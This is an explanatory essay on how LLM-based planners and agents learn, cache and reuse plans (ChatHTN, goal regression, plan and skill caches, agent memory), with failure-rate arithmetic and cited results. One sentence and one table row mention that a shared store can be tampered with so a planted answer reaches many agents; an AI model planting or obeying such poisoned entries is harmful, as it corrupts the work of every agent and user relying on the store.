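ChatHTN's learner follows the same pattern, with the operators in place of the rules about weight and the successful simulation in place of the proof. This is why a single answer from ChatGPT is enough and why the learner needs a formal model of the domain. Where the domain model is incomplete, a person can do some of the checking. In *L.E.A.R.N* (Smith and MacLellan, 2025), a language model proposes worked solutions and, if necessary, new operators, and a person verifies them instead of having to demonstrate each procedure. The system learned skills such as solving quadratic equations from fewer demonstrations than a version without the language model.

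A rule learned from one proof covers only the cases where the same proof works. The stacking rule doesn't cover a box on a heavy desk, and the plane method doesn't cover a package whose plane is somewhere else.

### How far the method reaches

This limit matters when the planner has to move ten packages from ap1 to ap2 with one plane. After the first delivery the plane is at ap2, so the new method doesn't apply to the second package and the planner queries the model again. A good answer is to fly the plane back to ap1 and then load, fly and unload as before. Regression through these four actions yields the preconditions that the package is at ap1 and the plane is at ap2.

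The learner replaces each object with a single variable, so ap2 becomes *d* both as the package's destination and as the plane's starting point. The second method then applies only if a plane is already at the destination. The plane finishes every leg at ap2, so the method covers the other eight packages, and the ten legs take two queries in total. But if the plane were at a third airport, the planner would need another query, even though the same four actions would work from there.

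Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, had already solved this problem for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Their program replaced every occurrence of a constant with its own variable, then made two variables equal only where the preconditions required it. In the original plan, the robot went from one room into the next and pushed a box back into the first. With the generalised plan, the robot could push the box into any room next to the one where the box was.

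A learner can also generalise too much. If one of the robot's operators can push boxes only out of a particular room, the robot has to go to that room, and a plan that replaces the room with a variable will often fail. Xu and Muñoz-Avila assume that the operators contain no such fixed objects, and note that otherwise the learner has to keep them.

Language models can also include unnecessary steps, such as driving a truck that has nothing to do with the flight. ChatHTN's learner turns the whole answer into a method, so every plan that uses the method would repeat the drive, and the method would apply only when a truck was in the right place. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by learning only from the shortest plans.

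### Testing the guarantee

Xu and Muñoz-Avila say that goal regression guarantees a learned method will achieve its task whenever its preconditions hold. This is true for the original objects, even if the learner doesn't check what the actions delete, because the answer has just run successfully. No action in it can have removed a fact that the rest of the answer still needed.

The guarantee can fail once variables replace the objects. Suppose a task is to take `pckA` from a depot to a bank and `pckB` from the same depot to a shop. `truck1` and `truck2` are both at the depot, and the model proposes these steps:

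1. Load `pckA` into `truck1`.
2. Load `pckB` into `truck2`.
3. Drive `truck1` to the bank.
4. Drive `truck2` to the shop.
5. Unload both packages.

This works, and regression gives the condition that both packages and both trucks start at the depot. In the stored method, the trucks become variables *t* and *u*. But nothing in the method requires *t* and *u* to be different trucks, so the planner can match both with `truck1`. It then loads both packages into `truck1` and drives it to the bank. The next step, driving `truck1` from the depot to the shop, is impossible because the truck has already left the depot. The method fails even though its preconditions held and one truck could have made both deliveries by visiting the bank and then the shop.

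The missing condition appears if regression works on the variables instead of the original objects. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, give a version that does this. Before the second drive, truck *u* must be at the starting place *s*. The first drive takes truck *t* from *s* to *d*, so *u* is at *s* afterwards only if

(*u* = *t* and *s* = *d*) or (at(*u*, *s*) and *u* ≠ *t*).

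In the first option, the truck drives to where it already is. If we exclude that option, the method needs the extra precondition *u* ≠ *t*.

Fikes and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a stored plan that pushes one box to one place and a second box to another. If the variables for the two boxes stood for the same box, the plan appeared to leave it in two places at once. Their program therefore recorded that the first box stays where it was pushed only if the two boxes are different.

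Sometimes the operators already contain such a condition. In the delivery domain that Hogg and Muñoz-Avila use in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Plan Traces*, a plane can't fly to the airport where it already is, and the learned method for a flight includes the condition that the two airports differ. ChatHTN's learner has no separate step for adding inequalities, so its methods probably include them only where the operators do.

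A faulty method still can't produce a wrong plan, because the precondition tests and the verifier task apply to stored methods too. If the planner matches both variables with `truck1`, it wastes some search and perhaps a query.

The planner also stores a method before it knows whether the rest of the plan will work, so it can learn from answers that are valid for their own task but flawed for the plan as a whole. This may do less harm than it seems. In the earlier fuel example, the model used up `plane1`'s fuel on a short flight that `plane2` could have made. The stored method has a variable in place of the plane, so a planner that tries every possible match could switch to `plane2` without another query.

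### What happened when ChatHTN learned

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the learner in two domains, with ten random problems in each. Each delivery problem had five package-transport tasks, and solutions took from just over 50 steps to almost 80. In each search-and-rescue problem, one drone had to scan an area and bring five survivors to safety one at a time, which took roughly 20 to 50 steps.

The researchers started with a complete handwritten library, removed one method and ran each problem three times, both with and without learning. They then put the method back and removed the next one. After each problem, the planner erased everything it had learned. The language model was GPT-4-turbo, and the work cost more than $300.

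Learning consistently reduced the number of queries, and the planner with learning solved at least as many problems, often more. Xu and Muñoz-Avila attribute the higher success rate to lower exposure to the model's errors.

The comparison is good evidence that the learner reduces queries, because both versions were tested on the same problems with the same gaps. Since the planner kept nothing between problems, the whole reduction came from repetition within a single problem. A planner in regular use would keep its methods and could avoid more queries.

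The evidence on success is weaker because each success rate comes from 30 runs, and two equally good planners could easily differ by ten percentage points through chance. A difference in the same direction for many of the removed methods is more convincing than a difference for any one method.

The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, though it is plausible. Learning reduces the number of queries, but it also gives the planner more options when backtracking, because the planner can match a stored method with a different truck or plane. Either change could raise the success rate. One could separate them by recording how often individual answers are wrong and checking whether the number of queries accounts for the extra failures.

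Both versions did badly when they lacked the method for a delivery between cities or for the whole rescue operation. ChatGPT then had to write a long sequence of primitive tasks. Learning could hardly have helped in search and rescue, because the top-level task comes up only once per problem and the planner erased the learned method before the next problem began.

Long answers are also harder to reuse. A method learned from a full delivery between cities might require a truck at the package's starting point, a plane at the first airport and a second truck at the other airport, while the method for the flight alone requires only the plane.

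### A method for two survivors can't rescue three

ChatHTN's learner stores a fixed sequence of primitive tasks, which is a problem when the number of steps depends on the situation. Suppose Maria and John are at a location called Zulu, and the task is to make sure no survivors remain there. The model proposes picking up Maria and flying her to safety, then returning for John.

The learner regresses the effect "no survivor is at Zulu". Before the drone picks up John, this becomes "no survivor except John is at Zulu", and before it picks up Maria, "no survivor except Maria and John is at Zulu". The method therefore fits a location with exactly two survivors. If the learner left out this condition, the planner could use the method at a location with three survivors, but the verifier task would fail because one survivor would still be there.

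The planner has to query the model again for each new number of survivors. The handwritten method avoids this because it is recursive, meaning its subtasks include the task itself. It rescues one survivor and then checks the same location again. A separate method ends the recursion by doing nothing when nobody is left. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's learner can't produce a recursive method because the model's answers contain only primitive tasks.

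HTN-MAKER, the older program that learns methods from example plans, can learn recursive methods. For each task accomplished in a plan, it learns methods from longer and longer stretches of the plan that end where the task is accomplished. It leaves out irrelevant actions, and a longer method can use a shorter one as a subtask.

For instance, Hogg and Muñoz-Avila describe a plan that ends with flying a package to its destination and unloading it. HTN-MAKER first learns that a package in a plane at the package's destination only needs to be unloaded. From the flight and the unloading together, it learns that if the plane is at another airport, the planner should fly it to the destination and then carry out the delivery task again. The planner can combine these methods in ways that didn't occur in the original plan.

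They tested this on 100 random delivery problems in four orders. When the planner failed on a problem, HTN-MAKER learned from a classical planner's solution to it. Averaged over the four orders, the planner failed on 5.75 problems and solved the rest with the methods learned so far. Hogg and colleagues later reported that the learned methods eventually covered nearly all problems in three domains.

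Recursive methods can also send the planner into an endless loop, which a fixed sequence of primitive tasks cannot do. In one example plan, a plane first flies empty to another airport to collect a package. From this, HTN-MAKER learned a method that delivers a package by flying a plane to some airport and then starting the delivery task again. The planner can repeat that forever without getting closer to the goal. This was a minor nuisance in the delivery domain but a serious problem in Blocksworld.

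### Learning from small problems first

In their October 2026 follow-up, Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed the restriction to primitive tasks. The model can now split a delivery between cities into a truck leg, a plane leg and another truck leg, and leave the details of each to the planner. This shortens answers and allows methods that contain other compound tasks.

It may also make the learned conditions less reliable. An operator lists everything an action changes, but the description of a compound task may list only the task's intended effects. The description of planeTransport, for example, includes the package's final location but omits the plane's movement. If regression relies on that description, it can miss a conflict with a later step that needs the plane at the first airport. The planner will detect the conflict only when it works out the details.

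The other change is that the planner can learn its methods before it faces a real problem. The procedure goes like this:

1. A program creates a very small random problem, such as one package that has to go to another city.
2. The language model writes a complete plan. It also lists the compound tasks the plan accomplishes and says which actions belong to each.
3. The program simulates the plan and discards it if an action is inapplicable or the main task's effects don't hold at the end.
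4. It turns each compound task into a separate exercise, which starts from the state the plan had reached when that task began.
5. The planner works through the exercises from the simplest tasks up to the original problem and learns methods as it goes.

In the delivery example, the exercises are the first truck leg, the plane leg, the second truck leg and finally the whole delivery. By the time the planner reaches the whole delivery, it already has methods for the three legs.

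The simulation checks the actions but not the model's list of which actions belong to which task. A mistake in that list can produce a useless exercise, but it shouldn't produce a wrong method, because the planner checks each decomposition again before learning from it.

They compared this curriculum with two alternatives. In one, a human expert wrote the exercises. In the other, the planner started with no methods and learned them on demand while solving the test problems. This is harder than the earlier test, where only one method was missing. The limit was 30 prompts.

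Transportation and SearchAndRescue are like the two earlier domains. Factory comes from a planning competition, and Mystery is Transportation with unrelated words in place of the usual names. The table shows the average number of facts in the state:

| Domain | Exercises | Small tests | Medium tests | Large tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 54 | 442 | 1,042 | 2,082 |
| Mystery | 54 | 406 | 806 | 1,606 |
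| SearchAndRescue | 32 | 308 | 408 | 608 |
| Transportation | 54 | 406 | 806 | 1,606 |

The planner that learned on demand ran out of prompts on the medium and large problems in Factory and Mystery. Xu and Muñoz-Avila attribute this to the repeated backtracking that follows a bad decomposition. The planner that did the exercises first already had most of the methods it needed, and it learned the missing few during the tests. With the expert's exercises, it needed no queries during the tests in any domain or at any problem size.

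Learning on demand worked in Transportation but failed on the larger Mystery problems. The two domains have the same structure and problems of the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that the model gave more bad decompositions when it could no longer tell from the names what the tasks were about. The failures also depend on the limit of 30 prompts, and the planner might have solved some of these problems with more prompts.

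Xu and Muñoz-Avila conclude that the curriculum greatly reduces the number of tokens needed for learning, but in Transportation and SearchAndRescue it used more tokens in total than learning on demand, because writing plans for the small exercises took more tokens than the methods later saved. In Factory and Mystery, token use on small test problems was about the same or lower. The methods still worked on states up to almost 40 times the size of those in the exercises, so the tokens spent on the exercises would matter less to someone with many more problems to solve in the same domain.

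## How reuse changes the failure rate

Suppose five packages each need a truck leg and then a plane leg, and the library has no method for either. That makes ten subtasks of two kinds. Assume each answer from the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. If the planner queries the model separately for each subtask, all ten answers are right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it instead queries the model once for each kind and reuses the answer, the plan depends on two answers, which are both right 81% of the time (0.9²).

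The average number of wrong legs stays the same. Ten fresh answers include 10 × 0.1 = 1 wrong one on average. With reuse, each kind has a 10% chance of a wrong stored answer, which then spoils all five of its legs, so the average is 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1. Reuse makes flawed plans rarer, but each one contains more errors:

| Wrong legs in the plan | Ten fresh answers | One stored answer per kind |
|---|---|---|
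| None | 35% | 81% |
| 1 to 4 | 65% | 0% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 19% |

Reuse is clearly better if a single wrong leg makes the whole job fail. But if a dispatcher can correct at most four misplaced packages, the job succeeds 99.8% of the time with fresh answers and only 81% of the time with stored ones.

Reuse also saves eight of the ten queries, which the planner can use to make the two answers more reliable. With five votes on each kind, a majority is wrong at most 0.9% of the time if the votes are independent, so the same ten queries give a fully correct plan 98% of the time.

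### Adding a check

The table gives the chance of a correct plan for the same ten legs:

| How the planner gets its answers | Ten fresh answers | One stored answer per kind |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 35% | 81% |
| Sound check, one attempt | 35% | 81% |
| Sound check, two attempts | 90% | 98% |
| Fallible check, unlimited attempts | 90% | 98% |
| No check, same error on every query of a kind | 81% | 81% |

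With a sound check, no wrong answer gets into the store, and every failure is a missing plan instead of a wrong action. The fallible check described earlier passes one wrong answer in ten, so 1.1% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Reuse helps more as the plan gets longer. For a plan with 100 legs of the same two kinds, fresh answers that pass the fallible check are all correct 33% of the time, while two stored answers, one for each kind, are both correct 98% of the time.

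If the model makes the same mistake on every query of a kind, as in the last row, reuse only saves queries. Real errors are probably a mixture of these repeated mistakes and random slips, and reuse protects a plan only from the slips. Suppose the model always gets 5% of kinds wrong, and random slips make up the rest of the 10% error rate. Ten fresh answers are then all correct 53% of the time, still well below the 81% for stored answers.

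### When the stored answer doesn't fit

So far, a right answer has stayed right in every case where the planner reuses it. To drop that assumption, let α be the chance that a fresh answer is wrong after any check, and *q* the chance that a right stored answer doesn't fit the next case. A plan with *n* subtasks of *m* kinds reuses answers *n* − *m* times, so

P(correct plan) = (1 − α)ᵐ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

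With fresh answers, the chance that the whole plan is correct is (1 − α)ⁿ. Reuse therefore improves on this only if *q* is smaller than α, whatever the number of subtasks or kinds. With α at 1.1% and *q* at 2%, the ten-leg plan is correct 83% of the time, compared with 90% for fresh answers. As models and checks improve, α falls, so matching must be more careful for reuse to help.

A stored answer can also become obsolete. If the airport starts requiring a security screening before loading, every stored plane leg that skips the screening becomes wrong. If *d* is the chance of such a change between one use and the next, (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) replaces 1 − *q* in the formula. With *q* and *d* both at 0.5%, the ten-leg plan is correct 90% of the time, which is almost no improvement over fresh answers. A bad match spoils only one leg, but an obsolete answer keeps failing until somebody replaces it.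 With *d* at 0.5%, the chance that an answer is obsolete by its hundredth reuse is 39%.

The formula assumes that a misfit makes the plan fail. In ChatHTN, a misfit usually leads only to some extra search or a new query, because the planner simulates a stored method every time it uses one.

### Four caches for agents

Most agents have no formal operators to simulate, so their caches need other safeguards.

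*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) stores plan outlines for agents that work with documents and tools. When a user asks for Costco's working capital ratio in 2019, a small model reduces the question to the keyword "working capital ratio". The stored outline is to find the current assets and current liabilities, then divide the assets by the liabilities. A later question about Best Buy in 2021 produces the same keyword, so a small model fills in the outline with the new company and year.

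*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) describes a cache for simulated robots that records which plan tends to follow which. After "go grasp target", for instance, the next plan was "put into container" about 60% of the time.

The other two systems store procedures, often called skills. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) attaches a contract to each skill, with its preconditions, its output, a test of that output and known ways the skill can fail. SkillCache, the system in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), starts from skills that people wrote as instructions. It turns the record of one finished run into programs that do the mechanical work, and leaves the steps that need judgement to the model.

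| System | What it stores | Test before storage | What counts as a match | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Plan Caching | A plan outline for each keyword | None in the published algorithm | The same keyword | The small model carries on without the large one |
| AgenticCache | Pairs of successive plans, with the range of situations seen | None during use | The same previous plan, in a situation within that range | A model in the background replaces the plan |
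| SkillOps | Procedures with contracts | A maintenance pass over the library, but no trial run | Similar text, and preconditions that hold | The planner substitutes or repairs the procedure |
| SkillCache | Programs, plus steps for the model | The programs must run again on the original request | The model decides from a short description | The model does the failed step itself |

Zhang and colleagues describe storing an outline after a run with correct outputs, but their pseudocode stores one after every finished run and never tests whether the answer was right.

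### Effects on cost and success

All these systems except SkillOps cut costs substantially. Agentic Plan Caching halved the cost on average and kept 96.6% of the accuracy of an agent that always used the large planner. On 200 finance questions, the cost fell from $4.03 to $1.86 and accuracy from 91% to 85.5%.

Zhang and colleagues report that answers from cached plans were about as accurate as the rest. But accuracy on the finance questions fell from 92% when the cache had room for one outline to 85.5% when it had room for 100. Some of the drop may be chance, and some may come from the small model that does the planning when the cache has a match. That model got only 54% right when it did all the planning.

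SkillCache used 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8 when an agent repeated a request. The agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.538 to 0.546 with Sonnet and from 0.692 to 0.690 with Opus. This fits the arithmetic above, in which reuse does not change the average number of errors. SkillCache also compiled the many first runs that had failed, because the compiler had no access to the scores. In ten cases the repeat used more tokens than the first run. In eight of these, the first run had scored zero and the repeat also failed.

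Reuse improves average performance if the stored answers come from a better model. When three open models used programs that SkillCache compiled from Claude's runs, their average scores rose by 12 to 25 percentage points.

A similar effect probably explains much of AgenticCache's success. Its cache started with plans from successful GPT-5 runs. Over 12 combinations of model and task, AgenticCache raised the success rate by an average of 22 percentage points, used 50% fewer tokens and cut waiting time by 65%. Almost nine-tenths of the gain in success rate came from three combinations, all using the smaller models GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano. With GPT-5 itself, the success rate changed by between −1.6 and +5.6 points.

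Starting from a good store explains only part of the improvement. When GPT-5-nano started with an empty cache, it still improved from 42.8% to 62.8% on long tasks, but it fell slightly on standard ones, from 61.7% to 58.3%.

SkillOps succeeded on 79.5% of household tasks, against 70.6% for the best alternative, with no extra queries to a model. Other agents gained only 0 to 2.9 points from using the library SkillOps had cleaned up, so most of the advantage seems to come from SkillOps's own planner, which tests preconditions and checks that each skill's output suits the next skill. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because agents received the correct objects for each step and their plans were compared with a reference sequence instead of being carried out.

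### Similar requests and proven preconditions

Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens when a cache accepts keywords that are merely similar. These are the results on the finance questions:

| Keywords must be | Questions answered from the cache | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | 85.5% | $1.86 |
| More than 80% similar | 54% | 83% | $1.15 |
| More than 60% similar | 64% | 77% | $0.93 |

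From the first row to the last, for every 100 questions, the cache handled 18 more and the agent got 8.5 more wrong. If nothing else changed, nearly half of the extra matches turned a right answer into a wrong one. For those matches, *q* was far above the large planner's error rate, so the agent would have been more accurate without them.

Comparing whole questions instead of keywords produced many false matches too. Two questions about the same company look alike even if they need different calculations.

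Even requests with identical wording can need different plans. The same flight request, for example, needs a longer plan when the plane is at another airport. Instead of relying on wording, ChatHTN tests the preconditions that its learner found by goal regression. This brings *q* close to zero relative to the formal model, and the simulation catches the few remaining misfits.

AgenticCache and SkillOps are somewhere in between. AgenticCache records the smallest and largest values that occurred when the robot used a plan, such as the number of objects it was holding, rather than the conditions the plan needs. A plan that worked with one object and with three will therefore also match a situation with two, although nobody has tried it there. SkillOps does test preconditions, but nothing proves that they are sufficient.

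Ranges alone were a weak safeguard. On a transport task, robots succeeded 24% of the time when they followed a fixed cache and 70.7% of the time when the background model could update the cache and replace bad plans.

Kim and colleagues describe two remaining problems. A plan can still look reasonable after the situation has changed, and two robots can each choose a sensible plan that needs the same cutting board. The background model often corrects this, but sometimes only after several steps.

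Matching by similarity is safer if the agent can fall back on the model. *MeCo* (2026) describes a planner for robot teams. It adapts the plan of a similar earlier task, and sends the task to a language model if this produces no valid plan. The fallback helps only when the agent detects that the plan is invalid. Agentic Plan Caching has no such fallback, so a badly matched task stays with the small model.

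### How wrong memories spread

In the simple arithmetic, a wrong stored answer does the same damage each time it is used. Agents that learn from their own past runs can do worse than this, because a wrong run can lead to another wrong run, which is also stored.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this with three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent looked up similar past cases and used them as examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for adding new runs:

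| Agent | Add nothing | Add every run | Add runs a language model approves | Add runs close to the known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

All three agents did worse when they added every run to memory than when they added none, though the last did only slightly worse. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent copied the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. In the driving test, Xiong and colleagues compared each agent with a version whose examples were all correct. For the agent that stored every run, the gap between the two widened as it completed more tasks.

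The results in the last column are optimistic, since an agent in real use doesn't have the right answers to compare with. Relying on a language model's approval is more realistic. This helped a lot with health records but did worse than adding nothing in the driving test.

The model in that study is old, but newer ones have similar trouble. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave Qwen3-Coder-Next 30 tasks that involve operating apps. It succeeded on 23% without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It completed about one task fewer with wrong skills than with none, which could easily be chance. It lost much more by having wrong skills instead of correct ones.

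The effect was clearer over many tasks. In one comparison, agents wrote themselves advice based on past runs and either kept it for later tasks or discarded it after one use. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, the rates were closer, at 96.0% and 92.7%.

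Deleting a wrong rule may not get rid of the error. Suppose an agent has stored the rule that a plane can pick up packages anywhere in the city, and has planned twenty deliveries with it. If someone deletes the rule but keeps the records of those deliveries, the agent may infer the rule from them again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

Their direct evidence for it is weak. In most of the six settings, rules that came from runs with a suspect rule in the prompt were more often suspect themselves. But a rule counted as suspect if agents did worse on the tasks where they used it, and those tasks may have been harder. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) supports the general idea. Errors in long conversations persisted mainly through updates to the model's stored memory, and repairing that memory worked better than correcting only the questions and feedback.

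A store that many agents share is also a target for tampering, because one planted answer can reach all of them.

### Checking at storage or at each use

A check before storage happens only once for each stored answer, so developers can make it thorough. Even a language model's review can help. In a test by Wang and colleagues, success on online shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before it went into the store. But adding the reviewed skills to the agent that discards its advice lowered its success from 56% to 44%.

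A check that only confirms that a program runs misses wrong answers. Ni and colleagues first tried compiling skills before any run. On 10 of 84 tasks, a program returned a wrong answer without an error message, and nine of those tasks scored zero. Compiling from a finished run and replaying the programs made them more dependable. But the replay used the original request, so it missed three skills containing values that should have changed with the request. These skills later gave wrong answers when the input was different. A second replay with a changed request could have exposed them.

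A check at each use can catch problems that didn't exist when the answer was stored. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes such a check for plans that one agent makes and another carries out. Suppose a planner chooses `plane1` from version 3 of the flight schedule, and the agent at the airport then downloads version 4. The agent's memory is up to date, but the plan is still based on the old schedule. The system records which versions each plan used and compares them with the current ones just before a protected action. If they differ, it allows one new plan and then blocks the action.

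The two kinds of check catch different problems:

| Problem | Check at storage | Check at each use |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was wrong from the start | Catches it once | Catches it, but repeats the work |
| The answer contains a value from the original request | Only if the test changes the request | Catches it if the value makes the new plan fail |
| The answer doesn't fit the new case | Misses it | Catches it |
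| The domain has changed, and so has its formal model | Misses it | Catches it |
| The domain has changed, but nobody has updated the model | Misses it | Only by observing real results |
| Someone has altered the stored answer | Misses it | Catches it if the altered plan fails the task |

These entries depend on the check being reliable. If a language model does the check, it may approve the same convincing mistake when the decomposition is stored and again each time it is used.

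Results from use can also show which stored runs to delete. Xiong and colleagues deleted runs that had repeatedly led to poor results, which raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. The gain depends on judging the results correctly. When a language model judged them, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

ChatHTN can check at both points because a simulation takes almost no compute. If each check needs another query, checking at every use loses much of the saving from reuse. It takes fewer queries to check thoroughly before storage, test only preconditions and versions at each use, and query the model again when one of those tests fails. Before skipping even those tests, an agent should measure how often stored answers fail to fit. If they fail to fit more often than fresh answers are wrong, the agent will get more plans right by querying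 the model every time.
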